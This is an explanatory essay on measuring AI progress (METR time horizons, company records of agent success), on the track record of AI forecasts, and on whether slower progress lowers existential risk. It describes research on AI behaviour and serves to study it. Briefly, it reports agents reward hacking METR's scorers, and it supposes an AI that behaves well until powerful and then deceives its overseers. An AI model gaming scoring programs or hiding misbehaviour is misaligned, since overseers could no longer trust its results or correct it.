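The 50% horizon has risen steeply. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, puts it at about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. A forum post, *METR Time Horizons*, estimates that the horizon has recently grown about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. It predicts that growth will return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning is no longer cheap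 to expand.

METR's chart can't show whether that slowdown has begun, because the tasks are too short. To locate a model's horizon, METR needs tasks that the model can do and tasks that it can't. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest ones, so the 95% range for its horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours. Lee concludes that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration of early 2026 was real or a statistical artifact. In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a newer Anthropic model, and said it considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

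Agents sometimes add to the uncertainty by reward hacking, which means finding a trick that satisfies the scoring program without doing the job. METR searches its runs for such tricks with language models, keywords and manual checks, and human reviewers then decide how to score the flagged runs. The measured time horizon is lower if they count a trick as a failure than if they miss it. When only a few tasks are long enough to matter, a handful of these decisions can shift the result considerably.

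### Half the time on tidy tasks

The psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus disputes how people interpret the chart. His *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, a reply to the excitement over Mythos, argues that 50% is a low bar and that reliability has always been generative AI's main problem. The tasks cover only software, and an engineer's real job may involve overseeing projects for months or years. He also attributes much of the recent progress to conventional tools built around the models, such as code interpreters and programs that verify answers, rather than to scaling.

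A model's measured time horizon depends heavily on the success rate required. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that METR, using an earlier version of the task collection, measured the model's horizon at about 4 hours 49 minutes for 50% success but only 27 minutes for 80%. Ord's model assumes a constant chance of failure per minute, which would put the 80% horizon at about a third of the 50% one, or 93 minutes. The much lower measured figure suggests that agents fail some short tasks for reasons that have little to do with length.

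In reply to the reliability objection, METR points out that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, and it expects the same of higher levels. It has not measured a 99% horizon, which would require many more tasks and very short ones. METR also found that a 50% success rate rarely means an even chance of success on each task. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. An agent like this can be quite dependable for someone who has learned which tasks to give it. This is less helpful to a company that wants to hand over a whole job, because the job will include tasks of every kind.

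Nathan Witkin's *Against the METR graph* goes further, arguing that METR's results are almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. The tasks have solutions that a program can score, involve no other people or agents, and seldom limit resources or punish mistakes. He also thinks the group of people whose times set the scale is too small and unrepresentative. METR acknowledges most of the criticism of its tasks. It found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their results were substantially worse when people judged the whole of their work than when automatic tests scored it.

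These are good reasons to doubt that a 12-hour horizon means AI can do 12 hours of an engineer's work. They are weaker reasons to think progress has slowed, since the tasks were just as tidy when GPT-4's horizon was four minutes. Marcus makes a stronger point about pace, noting that Mythos was not far off the existing trend on the ECI. This is evidence against a sudden acceleration in spring 2026, but it isn't evidence of a slowdown, because that trend was already rising.

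### What the companies' own records show

Until 2026, outsiders had little data on how well AI agents did real work inside the companies that build them. OpenAI has now published two sets of figures. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) described using another AI system to judge the outcome of tasks that researchers gave to coding agents and to estimate how long each task would have taken a person. Success rates had risen since January at several levels of difficulty, but over half of the successful four- to eight-hour tasks had needed a researcher to step in at least once.

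OpenAI's November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), measures how often agents completed tasks on their own. Between March and October, their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. "Jagged" refers to how much success varied by type of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 35% at launching them and 25% at writing the software that serves models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* also reports success rates of 69% for communication and 43% for building research infrastructure.

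In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technologist and author Ramez Naam (2026) compares these records with what the benchmarks would predict and argues that the predictions are far too high. At 80% success, the ECI implies a horizon for the same models that is 33 times what OpenAI's records show and 41 times what Google's show. For the best model available on 1 September, the implied horizon is 26.7 hours, which is 133 times the real horizon of about 12 minutes at OpenAI. Naam also finds that OpenAI's real horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict, and concludes that the gap is widening.

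Part of the gap may come from the benchmark estimate. METR did not measure the 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, and its tasks could not support such a measurement. The figure comes from converting ECI scores into horizons, and a small error in that conversion multiplies over a long extrapolation. Naam lists critics' objections that the ECI may be the wrong index, that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies, and that some of the tasks may be impossible. Impossible tasks could matter a great deal at the 80% level. If 15% of the requests are impossible, an agent that completes 90% of the others succeeds only 76.5% of the time overall and never reaches 80%, however short the task.

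Even so, METR's own caveats would lead one to expect a large gap. METR expects horizons for different kinds of economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude, and Naam's factor of 33 is about one and a half. He credits METR with trying to close the gap, most recently in a capability update of November 2026. His comparison is a strong argument against reading the METR chart as showing the length of job that a company can safely hand to an AI.

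On speed, OpenAI's records are less clear. A curve of the kind METR uses, drawn through the success rates for the two ranges of task length, gives very different answers at the two bars:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | about 50 minutes | about 2 hours 10 minutes |
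| Implied 80% horizon | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

On this rough calculation, the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, while the 80% horizon barely moved. The agents got much better at long tasks they used to fail almost every time, but only slightly more reliable on short ones. So Naam's finding of slow growth at 80% and OpenAI's finding of rapid improvement could both describe the same agents.

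The figures in the lower row are uncertain, however. If the October success rate on the longer tasks were 32% instead of 35%, the implied 80% horizon would be 28 minutes. The researchers may also have come to trust the agent more and given it harder and vaguer jobs, which would have held down its success rate even as it improved.

### METR's investigation of Anthropic

The strongest evidence that progress is accelerating comes from METR's work inside Anthropic. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR studied how much AI was speeding up the company's research, and it published its assessment on 5 November. Mowshowitz quotes the assessment at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic let METR see benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal surveys, and data on training computation, algorithmic efficiency, the amount of code staff wrote and spending on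 AI agents. METR also interviewed about 15 key employees. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it thought too sensitive.

METR's main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR also considered other evidence and judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though the true figure might be as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times.

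METR was confident that training computation had not grown faster than before, so it ruled this out as the cause of the acceleration. It attributed around 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, though Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that METR considered this share very uncertain. On the simplest reading, AI supplied about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and Anthropic would have sped up by only about a fifth without it. METR thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff said that AI helped mainly as an assistant to human researchers, and that there were some signs it would soon contribute more on its own.

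METR also saw no significant bottleneck in algorithms, data, or computation for training and experiments that would stop the acceleration within 12 months. This is hard to reconcile with the AI100 panel's view that scaling is running into limits on data and computation. METR had private data from a company at the frontier, while the AI100 panel surveyed the field as a whole. But METR was not confident in its assessment, because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more detailed information.

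Outsiders can check very little of this. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic, which could redact anything that was not public, removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including the analysis of bottlenecks. METR could publish its conclusions and disclose that material had been redacted. In a statement included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make the work harder to verify, but argues that the details are commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster.

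Readers therefore have to rely on METR's judgment and independence. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR takes no payment from AI companies for its work, though they give it access to their models and let it use them for free. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and a report of rapid progress could help the sale. But METR concluded that Anthropic's own public risk report in August had understated the acceleration. Mowshowitz adds that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration before it saw the data.

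Mowshowitz concedes that someone who looks only at released models could see a single jump at Mythos and no other change in the rate of progress. Anthropic had already reported a 1.7-fold acceleration with its Haiku 5.5 model, and METR reached 1.9 by adding newer, unreleased Anthropic models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three of these between July and October. Outside observers may therefore notice an acceleration or a slowdown several months late.

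Two further problems would remain even with full access. AECI consists of easily verified tasks, so it may overstate progress in other work. And the 1.9 is relative to Anthropic's growth before late 2025, which METR warns may have been unusually slow. If a normal rate would have been 20% higher, the acceleration falls from 1.9 to about 1.6. METR may also have underestimated the effect, since automating more research tasks could speed up progress further.

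### What researchers say about their own speed

Anthropic's staff reported much larger gains than METR did. In informal polls on the company's chat system, users of its most capable internal model estimated on average that AI made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because respondents put little effort into their answers and an individual's productivity gain is not the same as the company's.

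Earlier in the year, METR (2026) surveyed people who use AI at work and distinguished speed, the time a task takes, from value, what a team or its managers would want from the work. Speed increases more than value when AI makes it easy to do things that were never worth doing, such as a tenth version of a chart. In a review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) objected that the company's staff survey had a small sample and badly framed questions, and that earlier research had shown that accurate answers to such questions are hard to get.

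Counting code avoids the guesswork but doesn't measure how much the code accomplishes. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. From this figure, METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) used standard economic models to estimate that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's total output, assuming each line of code was as good and as concise as before. Some of his colleagues disagree, and the assumption is a large one, because an AI that writes wordy code will produce more lines for the same result.

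### Counting the cost of AI research

METR has also tried to measure AI's research ability without relying on people's impressions. It used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest in which volunteers compete to train a small language model in the shortest time. Since May 2024, 82 successive improvements have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes how METR compared how much people and AI agents would have to spend to achieve the same gain. METR calls the budget at which the two do equally well the expenditure horizon. AI agents are more cost-effective than people below that budget and less cost-effective above it.

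To estimate the human effort behind each improvement, METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and also had Claude Opus 4.6 make its own estimate. Both methods gave about 16 hours of work for each 1% gain in speed, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour, with most of the time spent on ideas that failed. METR then gave six AI models up to $10,000 per run and a version of the code that people had already improved 78 times. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were noise, while GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. The expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300.

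The task has a fixed goal and time decides the winner, so messiness can't explain the agents' modest result. By that stage the easy improvements had already been made, and further ones required new ideas. The contest's maintainer thought he could use about 70% of the agents' suggestions, but he found many of them unoriginal. He did admire one low-level optimization by GPT-5.5. METR considers the human costs very uncertain, and newer models may do better. The trend across models is still upward, since those from 2025 achieved nothing and those from 2026 roughly matched what a human researcher would do with a few thousand dollars.

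### Fast on tests, uneven at work

Rapid gains on benchmarks can easily coincide with modest gains in ordinary work. Much of a researcher's work has no answer key, unlike the problems that developers use for reinforcement learning and benchmarks. A new method may look promising for weeks before anyone knows whether it helps, and somebody has to decide whether to continue before then.

An unreliable agent can still save time if people can check its work quickly. Suppose a researcher spends 10 minutes describing a three-hour task to an agent that succeeds 46% of the time, and another 20 minutes checking the result. If she does the task herself whenever the agent fails, she spends a little over two hours on average. If checking takes 90 minutes, the average rises to about three hours and 20 minutes, longer than doing the task without the agent. TechRadar reports that OpenAI's researchers often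 have to supervise agents closely, because output that looks finished can contain mistakes that take a lot of work to correct.

Large gains for individuals also shrink when only part of their work gets faster. Someone who becomes 12 times as fast at 55% of a job, and no faster at the rest, finishes the whole job in about half the time. So the estimates from Anthropic's staff and METR's estimate for the company could both be right. OpenAI expects its researchers to spend a growing share of their effort on the tasks that are hardest to automate, and it expects those tasks to limit further progress. It also expects computation to become a tighter limit.

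At OpenAI, deciding what to try is still the slow part. High-level planning made up a very small share of what its agents wrote in August. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, researchers there attributed the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra mostly to people, though some who worked on pretraining had developed ideas together with an agent. One of them still thought he could judge which ideas deserved attention better than an agent could, but he was not at all sure how long that would last.

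## How have past forecasts of a slowdown and of rapid progress turned out?

People who expected AI to slow down have mostly given no date or test that could prove them wrong. Those who expected rapid progress have given many more numbers, so their errors are easier to find. Their forecasts have been close on benchmark scores, too low on revenue and too early on many other things.

### Forecasts of a wall

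The best-known forecast of a slowdown is Gary Marcus's essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, published in Nautilus in 2022, eight months before ChatGPT was released. Marcus wrote that deep learning, the training of large neural networks, was "perhaps already approaching a point of diminishing returns". As evidence, he said that larger models had become more fluent but had begun to falter on truthfulness, reasoning and common sense. He and the computer scientist Ernest Davis had given GPT-3 a story in which a thirsty person with a cold pours a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice. In GPT-3's continuation, the person drinks the mixture and dies.

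Marcus argued that scaling alone would not produce trustworthy AI, and that developers would probably need hybrid systems, which combine neural networks with the rule-based symbol manipulation of ordinary software. He did not predict that AI would stop improving. He later told Communications of the ACM that the essay was about why scaling would not lead to AGI.

Marcus's essay was a misleading guide to how AI reasoning would develop over the next few years. The best score on FrontierMath rose from 2% in late 2024 to about 41% a year later, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. The essay has held up better as a claim about pure scaling, because much of the recent progress came from reinforcement learning and inference-time compute. Today's agents also run code and use conventional programs. The essay gave no test for whether this is the hybrid approach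 Marcus recommended, as he can claim, or ordinary tool use, as his critics can.

Marcus's essay also describes an older forecast that failed in a similar way. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that the simplest neural networks had severe limits, and they doubted that more complex ones would do much better. Their proof was correct, but Marcus calls their doubts "unduly pessimistic". Enthusiasm for neural networks cooled for more than a decade.

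The reports of a plateau in November 2024 were probably right that larger training runs were bringing smaller gains, but wrong that this would slow progress. OpenAI released Orion, the model that had reportedly disappointed, as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. A year later the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that no leading company had yet carried out a substantially larger training run, though it was very unsure. But within weeks of the reports, OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3. According to Epoch AI, o3 raised the best score on FrontierMath from 2% to 24%, and on SWE-bench Verified from 55% to 71.7%.

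The release of GPT-5 in August 2025 revived the argument. Many users thought it was a small improvement after a long wait. Marcus called it overhyped, and the computer scientist Cal Newport asked in *The New Yorker* what would happen if AI did not get much better than this. Few critics said how large a slowdown they expected. Six months later, METR's measured 50% time horizon had roughly quadrupled. If the AI Futures Project is right about training runs, GPT-5 did not show what a much larger run would achieve.

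### Promises with a deadline

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton told a conference in Toronto that people should "stop training radiologists now", saying it was obvious that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years. Marcus replied in 2022 that AI had not replaced a single radiologist. That doesn't quite test the forecast, since software could read scans better than radiologists without replacing them. Radiologists also weigh a patient's history, which most radiology systems of the time ignored. But Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists only made sense if better software would soon replace them.

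Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, made a more accurate forecast in a 2021 essay. He expected that within a few years computers would be able to think, read legal documents and give medical advice. Chatbots now do the last two every day, but people disagree as much as they did in 2021 about whether computers can think.

Dario Amodei said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. In May 2026, eight months after that period ended, AI was writing over 80% of the code Anthropic merged, according to the company's post "When AI builds itself". That is a very large change, but not clearly the one Amodei predicted. OpenAI set itself two goals in October 2025: an automated research "intern" by September 2026 and a full AI researcher by March 2028. In September 2026, it announced that it had met the first goal, by its own measurements and its own definition of an intern.

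The boldest forecasts have not yet reached their deadlines. Anthropic forecast "powerful AI" by early 2027, a term its CEO, Dario Amodei, uses for systems smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, a post from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, gives the company some credit for making a prediction at all, but says it should have been more precise and included milestones along the way. The post also concludes that the prediction is unlikely to come true.

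Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted AGI by 2027 in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. A forum post, *Situational awareness: a two year scorecard* (2026), grades eight of his major predictions. Three are on track, two are open, two are too early to grade and one is clearly wrong. He had expected models that anyone can download to become less important, but they have not.

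### AI 2027 and its grades

The most detailed forecast of rapid progress is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published on 3 April 2025. In it, AI takes over coding at a leading company in early 2027, and superintelligence follows by the end of the year. The title misled many readers about what its authors believed. They later added a note saying that 2027 had been their modal year, the single most likely one, while their medians (the dates by which they gave AGI a 50% chance) were somewhat later. One of them, Eli Lifland, said in episode 50 of the podcast AXRP (2026) that the scenario's timeline had been close to Daniel Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. Lifland's own median for a superhuman coder was 2030.

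*Checking in on AI-2027*, an outside review, found that by September 2025 events were only about a month behind the scenario, though it noted that the predictions it checked were the easiest to verify. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) was stricter. In it, Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, compared each quantity's actual progress with its predicted progress and found that overall progress was about 65% as fast as predicted. At that pace, something the scenario placed 21 months after publication would take about 32 months.

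The average combines very different results:

- The authors expected the best SWE-bench Verified score to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, and it reached only 74.5%.
- They expected OpenAI's annualized revenue to reach $18 billion, and it reached about $20 billion.
- They expected a $500 billion valuation for the leading company in June 2025, and OpenAI reached it in October.
- METR's 80% time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of their model, but at only 0.66 times the pace on the graph they had originally shared, which contained an error.

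The result also depends on how the predictions are averaged. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged within categories first, because seven of the 15 individual predictions were about computing power. Weighting all 15 equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project put the pace at 70 to 90%, and Kokotajlo used 75%. Some of the improvement may come from the choice of predictions rather than faster progress, because the authors had dropped the old mid-2025 benchmark forecasts, including the poor one for SWE-bench. They also acknowledged failed predictions that a pace score doesn't capture well. China's government had not merged the country's AI projects, as far as they knew, and a survey measure of public concern about AI had barely moved.

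The forecasters graded their own predictions, which is reason for some suspicion, but their grading is unusually open, with a public spreadsheet and several acknowledged errors. A more serious limitation is that the predictions due so far concern AI products, money and computing power. The scenario's central claim is that automated research will lead to superintelligence within a year, and being 75% right about the period before research is automated is weak evidence about what happens afterward.

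### How groups of forecasters have done

Individual forecasts are easy to cherry-pick, but Epoch AI's review covers all 421 people who answered a survey about what AI would do in 2025. Most had some professional or academic experience in AI, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. Their median forecasts compare with the outcomes as follows.

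| Measure | When the survey opened | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine learning problems; human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6%, corrected from 66.3% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
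| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The forecasters did well on benchmarks, though some answered after o3 had raised two of the starting scores. They did much worse on AI's effects outside the laboratory. The revenue question gave an outdated starting figure, but Epoch AI calculates that even with the correct one, the growth rates forecasters expected would have put revenue at about $19 billion at most.

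People who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted benchmark results about as accurately as those who expected them later, so a year of results could not show which group was right about timelines. The two groups can agree on next year's results and still disagree about what they mean. That is mostly how Lifland differs from Ege Erdil, an economist of AI who has argued that AGI is decades away.

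The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, makes about ten predictions each year for the following 12 months and grades them itself. Of 69 predictions made from 2018 to 2025, it counts 33 hits (48%), 13 partial hits and 23 misses. The hit rate is hard to interpret without knowing how difficult the predictions were, but it shows how often informed people are wrong about AI only a year ahead.

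Over longer periods, experts have more often underestimated the pace of progress. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at a philanthropic foundation, gave a median estimate of about 2050 for when developers could afford enough computation to train an AI able to transform the economy. A retrospective by Scott Alexander, quoted in a reader's comment on the LessWrong copy of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, finds that she was close on spending and the price of computation. But she assumed that algorithms would become 30% more efficient each year, and the actual figure was about 200%. Over five years, efficiency grows less than 4-fold at 30% a year and 243-fold at 200%. She based the 30% figure mainly on a study of AlexNet, an old image-recognition network on which researchers had already made most of the easy gains.

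The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) regularly surveys AI experts and superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events. In its 2026 report on the future of AI research, FRI concluded from recent benchmark results that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. AI Impacts, a research group, has asked thousands of published AI researchers when machines will do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median answer was 2060 in the 2022 survey, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in a later survey.

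Most of these revisions bring the date closer, but some push it later. On Metaculus, a public forecasting site, the median forecast for the first general AI system was about 50 years away in 2020. By early 2025 the median was about 2031, and in July 2026 it was October 2032. Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder, an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human software engineers, moved later during 2025, reaching late 2029. By April 2026 he had moved it earlier, to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

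### The revisions of November 2026

METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before led to the sharpest revision yet. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that the finding implied a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI, which would put actual progress five months ahead of *AI 2027* on that measure. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive of the three versions, had put the chance of an acceleration that large below 4%. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood, had expected an acceleration of between 1.15-fold and 1.3-fold for the year.

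Lifland and colleagues now forecast that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027. Lifland's median had been about 2030. They define the milestone as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They support the new date with several calculations. Extending the recent rate of improvement in research taste, the judgment needed to choose and interpret experiments, gives July or September 2027. Extending Anthropic's data on how much of its research is automated gives late 2027, and extending employees' reports of their own productivity gives mid-2028. Their full model, restricted to runs that match METR's estimate, gives a median of February 2027.

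Most of these calculations use information from the same company, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. METR's estimate influenced Lifland and colleagues more than any other source, but METR warns in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and acknowledge that their modeling may contain errors, though they doubt that any would change the main conclusion.

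Others also came to expect faster progress, though not always to the same degree. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had guessed that full recursive self-improvement would become possible in 2028 but now thinks 2027 is more likely. NDTV's *AI Could Start Improving Itself By 2027* (2026) attributes the change partly to TasteVal, a new test of research taste in which Anthropic's Opus 5.5 beat a baseline set by 24 human experts. The test covers designing experiments and interpreting their results, but not choosing the problem. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra, now at METR, writes that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worries that some people are overreacting.

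### Why the dates don't line up

| Forecaster | What has to exist | Date or probability | Condition or type of claim |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably in 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 35–65% before 2028, depending on the author | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
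| Mowshowitz, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Below 50% in 2027; surprised if nothing close by end of 2028 | Nobody acts to slow progress |
| OpenAI | AI researcher that can advance deep learning and alignment | March 2028 | A company target |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI that passes a set of mostly written tests | August 2028 | Crowd median |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | General AI, including a robotic assembly task | October 2032 | Crowd median |
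| AI Impacts, latest survey | Machines better and cheaper than people at every task | 2042 | 50% estimate, if science continues without major disruption |
| FRI superforecasters, spring 2026 | AI better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047 | Median, if it arrives before 2100 |
| FRI experts, spring 2026 | The same | 2050 | Median, if it arrives before 2100 |

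Metaculus's harder question requires a robot that can assemble a model car. A superhuman AI researcher could exist in 2027 even if robots still could not do this, so both forecasts could be right. The AI Impacts definition also takes cost into account, so a machine that did a job better than a person but at ten times the price would not meet it.

Wording alone can change a forecast by decades. In a 2023 AI Impacts survey, researchers' median date for when machines could do every task was 2047, but their median date for when every occupation could be fully automated was 2116. The two events should come at nearly the same time, because an occupation consists of tasks. Since the medians for such similar questions were 69 years apart, the researchers probably didn't have a precise date in mind.

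Forecast dates also depend on the conditions attached to them. FRI's experts gave a median chance of 80% that most of the panel will agree AGI exists before 2100. If half of that falls before 2050, they give AGI by 2050 roughly a 40% chance and think it more likely than not only by some later year. Lifland and colleagues assume that nobody substantially slows development, but The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI have supported Amodei's call for a voluntary slowdown. If companies carry one out and 2027 passes without an automated researcher, the forecast will not have been wrong, because its assumption did not hold, but readers who planned around 2027 will have relied on the wrong date.

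The forecasts disagree even after allowing for their different definitions. An AI that outperforms top experts at all cognitive work would easily meet FRI's definition, so an author who gives such an AI a 65% chance of arriving before 2028 disagrees with the median expert by more than 20 years. FRI surveyed its panel in April and May, before METR's report, and some members may since have moved their dates earlier.

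The record gives little reason for confidence in forecasts of either a slowdown or rapid progress. Experts have repeatedly underestimated benchmark progress, so a forecaster who rules out AGI by 2027 because it sounds too soon is repeating a common mistake. Forecasts of real-world progress have sometimes been too high and sometimes too low, and Naam's comparison of company records with benchmarks suggests that real research may be much harder to automate than benchmark scores would suggest. No forecast of AGI made in the past decade has yet been confirmed. A single report moved Lifland's median forecast by about three years, and a report next spring that the acceleration had stalled could move it back. Anyone whose median can change that much on one piece of evidence should spread their probability over many years, with substantial shares on both the next two years and the years after 2040.

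## If progress slows, does existential risk fall?

If the slow-progress view is right, AI that could match human researchers is still decades away. Step 3 of the argument is that existential risk is then small, or at any rate not urgent. It follows fairly easily that the risk is not urgent, at least for dangers that need advanced AI, since they can't arise before the AI exists. It is harder to show that the risk is small, because a delay lowers the total risk only if the AI never arrives or people use the extra time to make it safer.

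### A worked example

All the figures in this example are invented. In the fast case, dangerous AI has a 50% chance of arriving within five years and a 90% chance of arriving within thirty. If it arrives, it has a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe. In the slow case, it has a 10% chance of arriving within five years and a 70% chance within thirty. If it arrives in the first five years, the chance of catastrophe is still 10%, but the average for arrivals across all thirty years is 5%, because safety researchers have had longer to work.

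| | Fast case | Slow case | Slow case, no progress on safety |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dangerous AI arrives within 5 years | 50% | 10% | 10% |
| Dangerous AI arrives within 30 years | 90% | 70% | 70% |
| Catastrophe, if it arrives within 5 years | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Catastrophe, if it arrives within 30 years | 10% | 5% | 10% |
| Total risk over 5 years | 5% | 1% | 1% |
| Total risk over 30 years | 9% | 3.5% | 7% |

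Slower progress cuts the five-year risk by four-fifths, to 1%, but the thirty-year risk by only about three-fifths, to 3.5%. A five-year forecast therefore omits 2.5 of those 3.5 percentage points.

The last column shows the slow case if nobody learns to make AI safer in the meantime. Slower arrival alone lowers the thirty-year risk from 9% to 7%, and safety work lowers it further to 3.5%. Over a century, dangerous AI might be almost certain to arrive at either pace, in which case delay without better safety would barely reduce the risk.

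Waiting could even make things worse. If AI in the slow case had a 13% chance of causing a catastrophe on arrival, the thirty-year risk would be back at about 9%. That is conceivable, because cheaper chips and better algorithms could by then put dangerous AI within reach of many more groups, including careless ones. Anyone who argues that slow progress is safe therefore has to explain what will make AI safer during the wait.

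### Why slow change might be safer

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have the most developed explanation. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, treats AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity, with large effects that people can keep under control. They distinguish four stages: the invention of AI methods, the development of products, the decision to use those products, and their spread through society. They think most benefits and risks come from use, so the later stages determine how quickly those benefits and risks appear.

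Those stages have been slow before. Electric generators had little effect on productivity figures for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and working methods. Self-driving cars took more than two decades, because developers could test each version on real roads only as far as safety allowed. A program from the company Epic for predicting sepsis looked accurate in testing but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. Failures like this make hospitals cautious about the next product.

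None of this depends on diminishing returns from scaling. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor write that AI's effects will be gradual "even if capabilities continue to advance rapidly". They found it strange that interest in their essay rose after GPT-5 disappointed people. They reject a plateau in benchmark scores as grounds for their conclusion.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about safety is also largely separate from their argument about the economy. People who fear superintelligence usually assume that very capable AI will gain power, so they focus on giving it good goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather stop capable AI from gaining power. They point to audits, monitoring, circuit breakers that halt a system when it crosses a safety threshold, and rules that give each program only the access it needs. Organizations also test a system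 on minor jobs before they trust it with important ones. If a robot tries to steal paperclips when asked to fetch them quickly, its owner will switch it off long before anyone lets it run a factory.

In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also call for resilience, the capacity of a society to absorb harm and recover. Its sources include a free press, technical expertise in government, early warning systems and protection for whistleblowers. They expect most of these to help even if AI turns out not to be a normal technology.

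In the worked example, all this would lower the chance of catastrophe when advanced AI arrives. People would see AI fail while it controlled very little, and correct it before giving it more control. This works well for failures that show up early, but less well for a system that behaves well until it has enough power to misbehave. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an engineering problem, and note that developers can inspect a model's internals. Their essay does not cover military AI, where the pressure to skip careful testing may be greatest.

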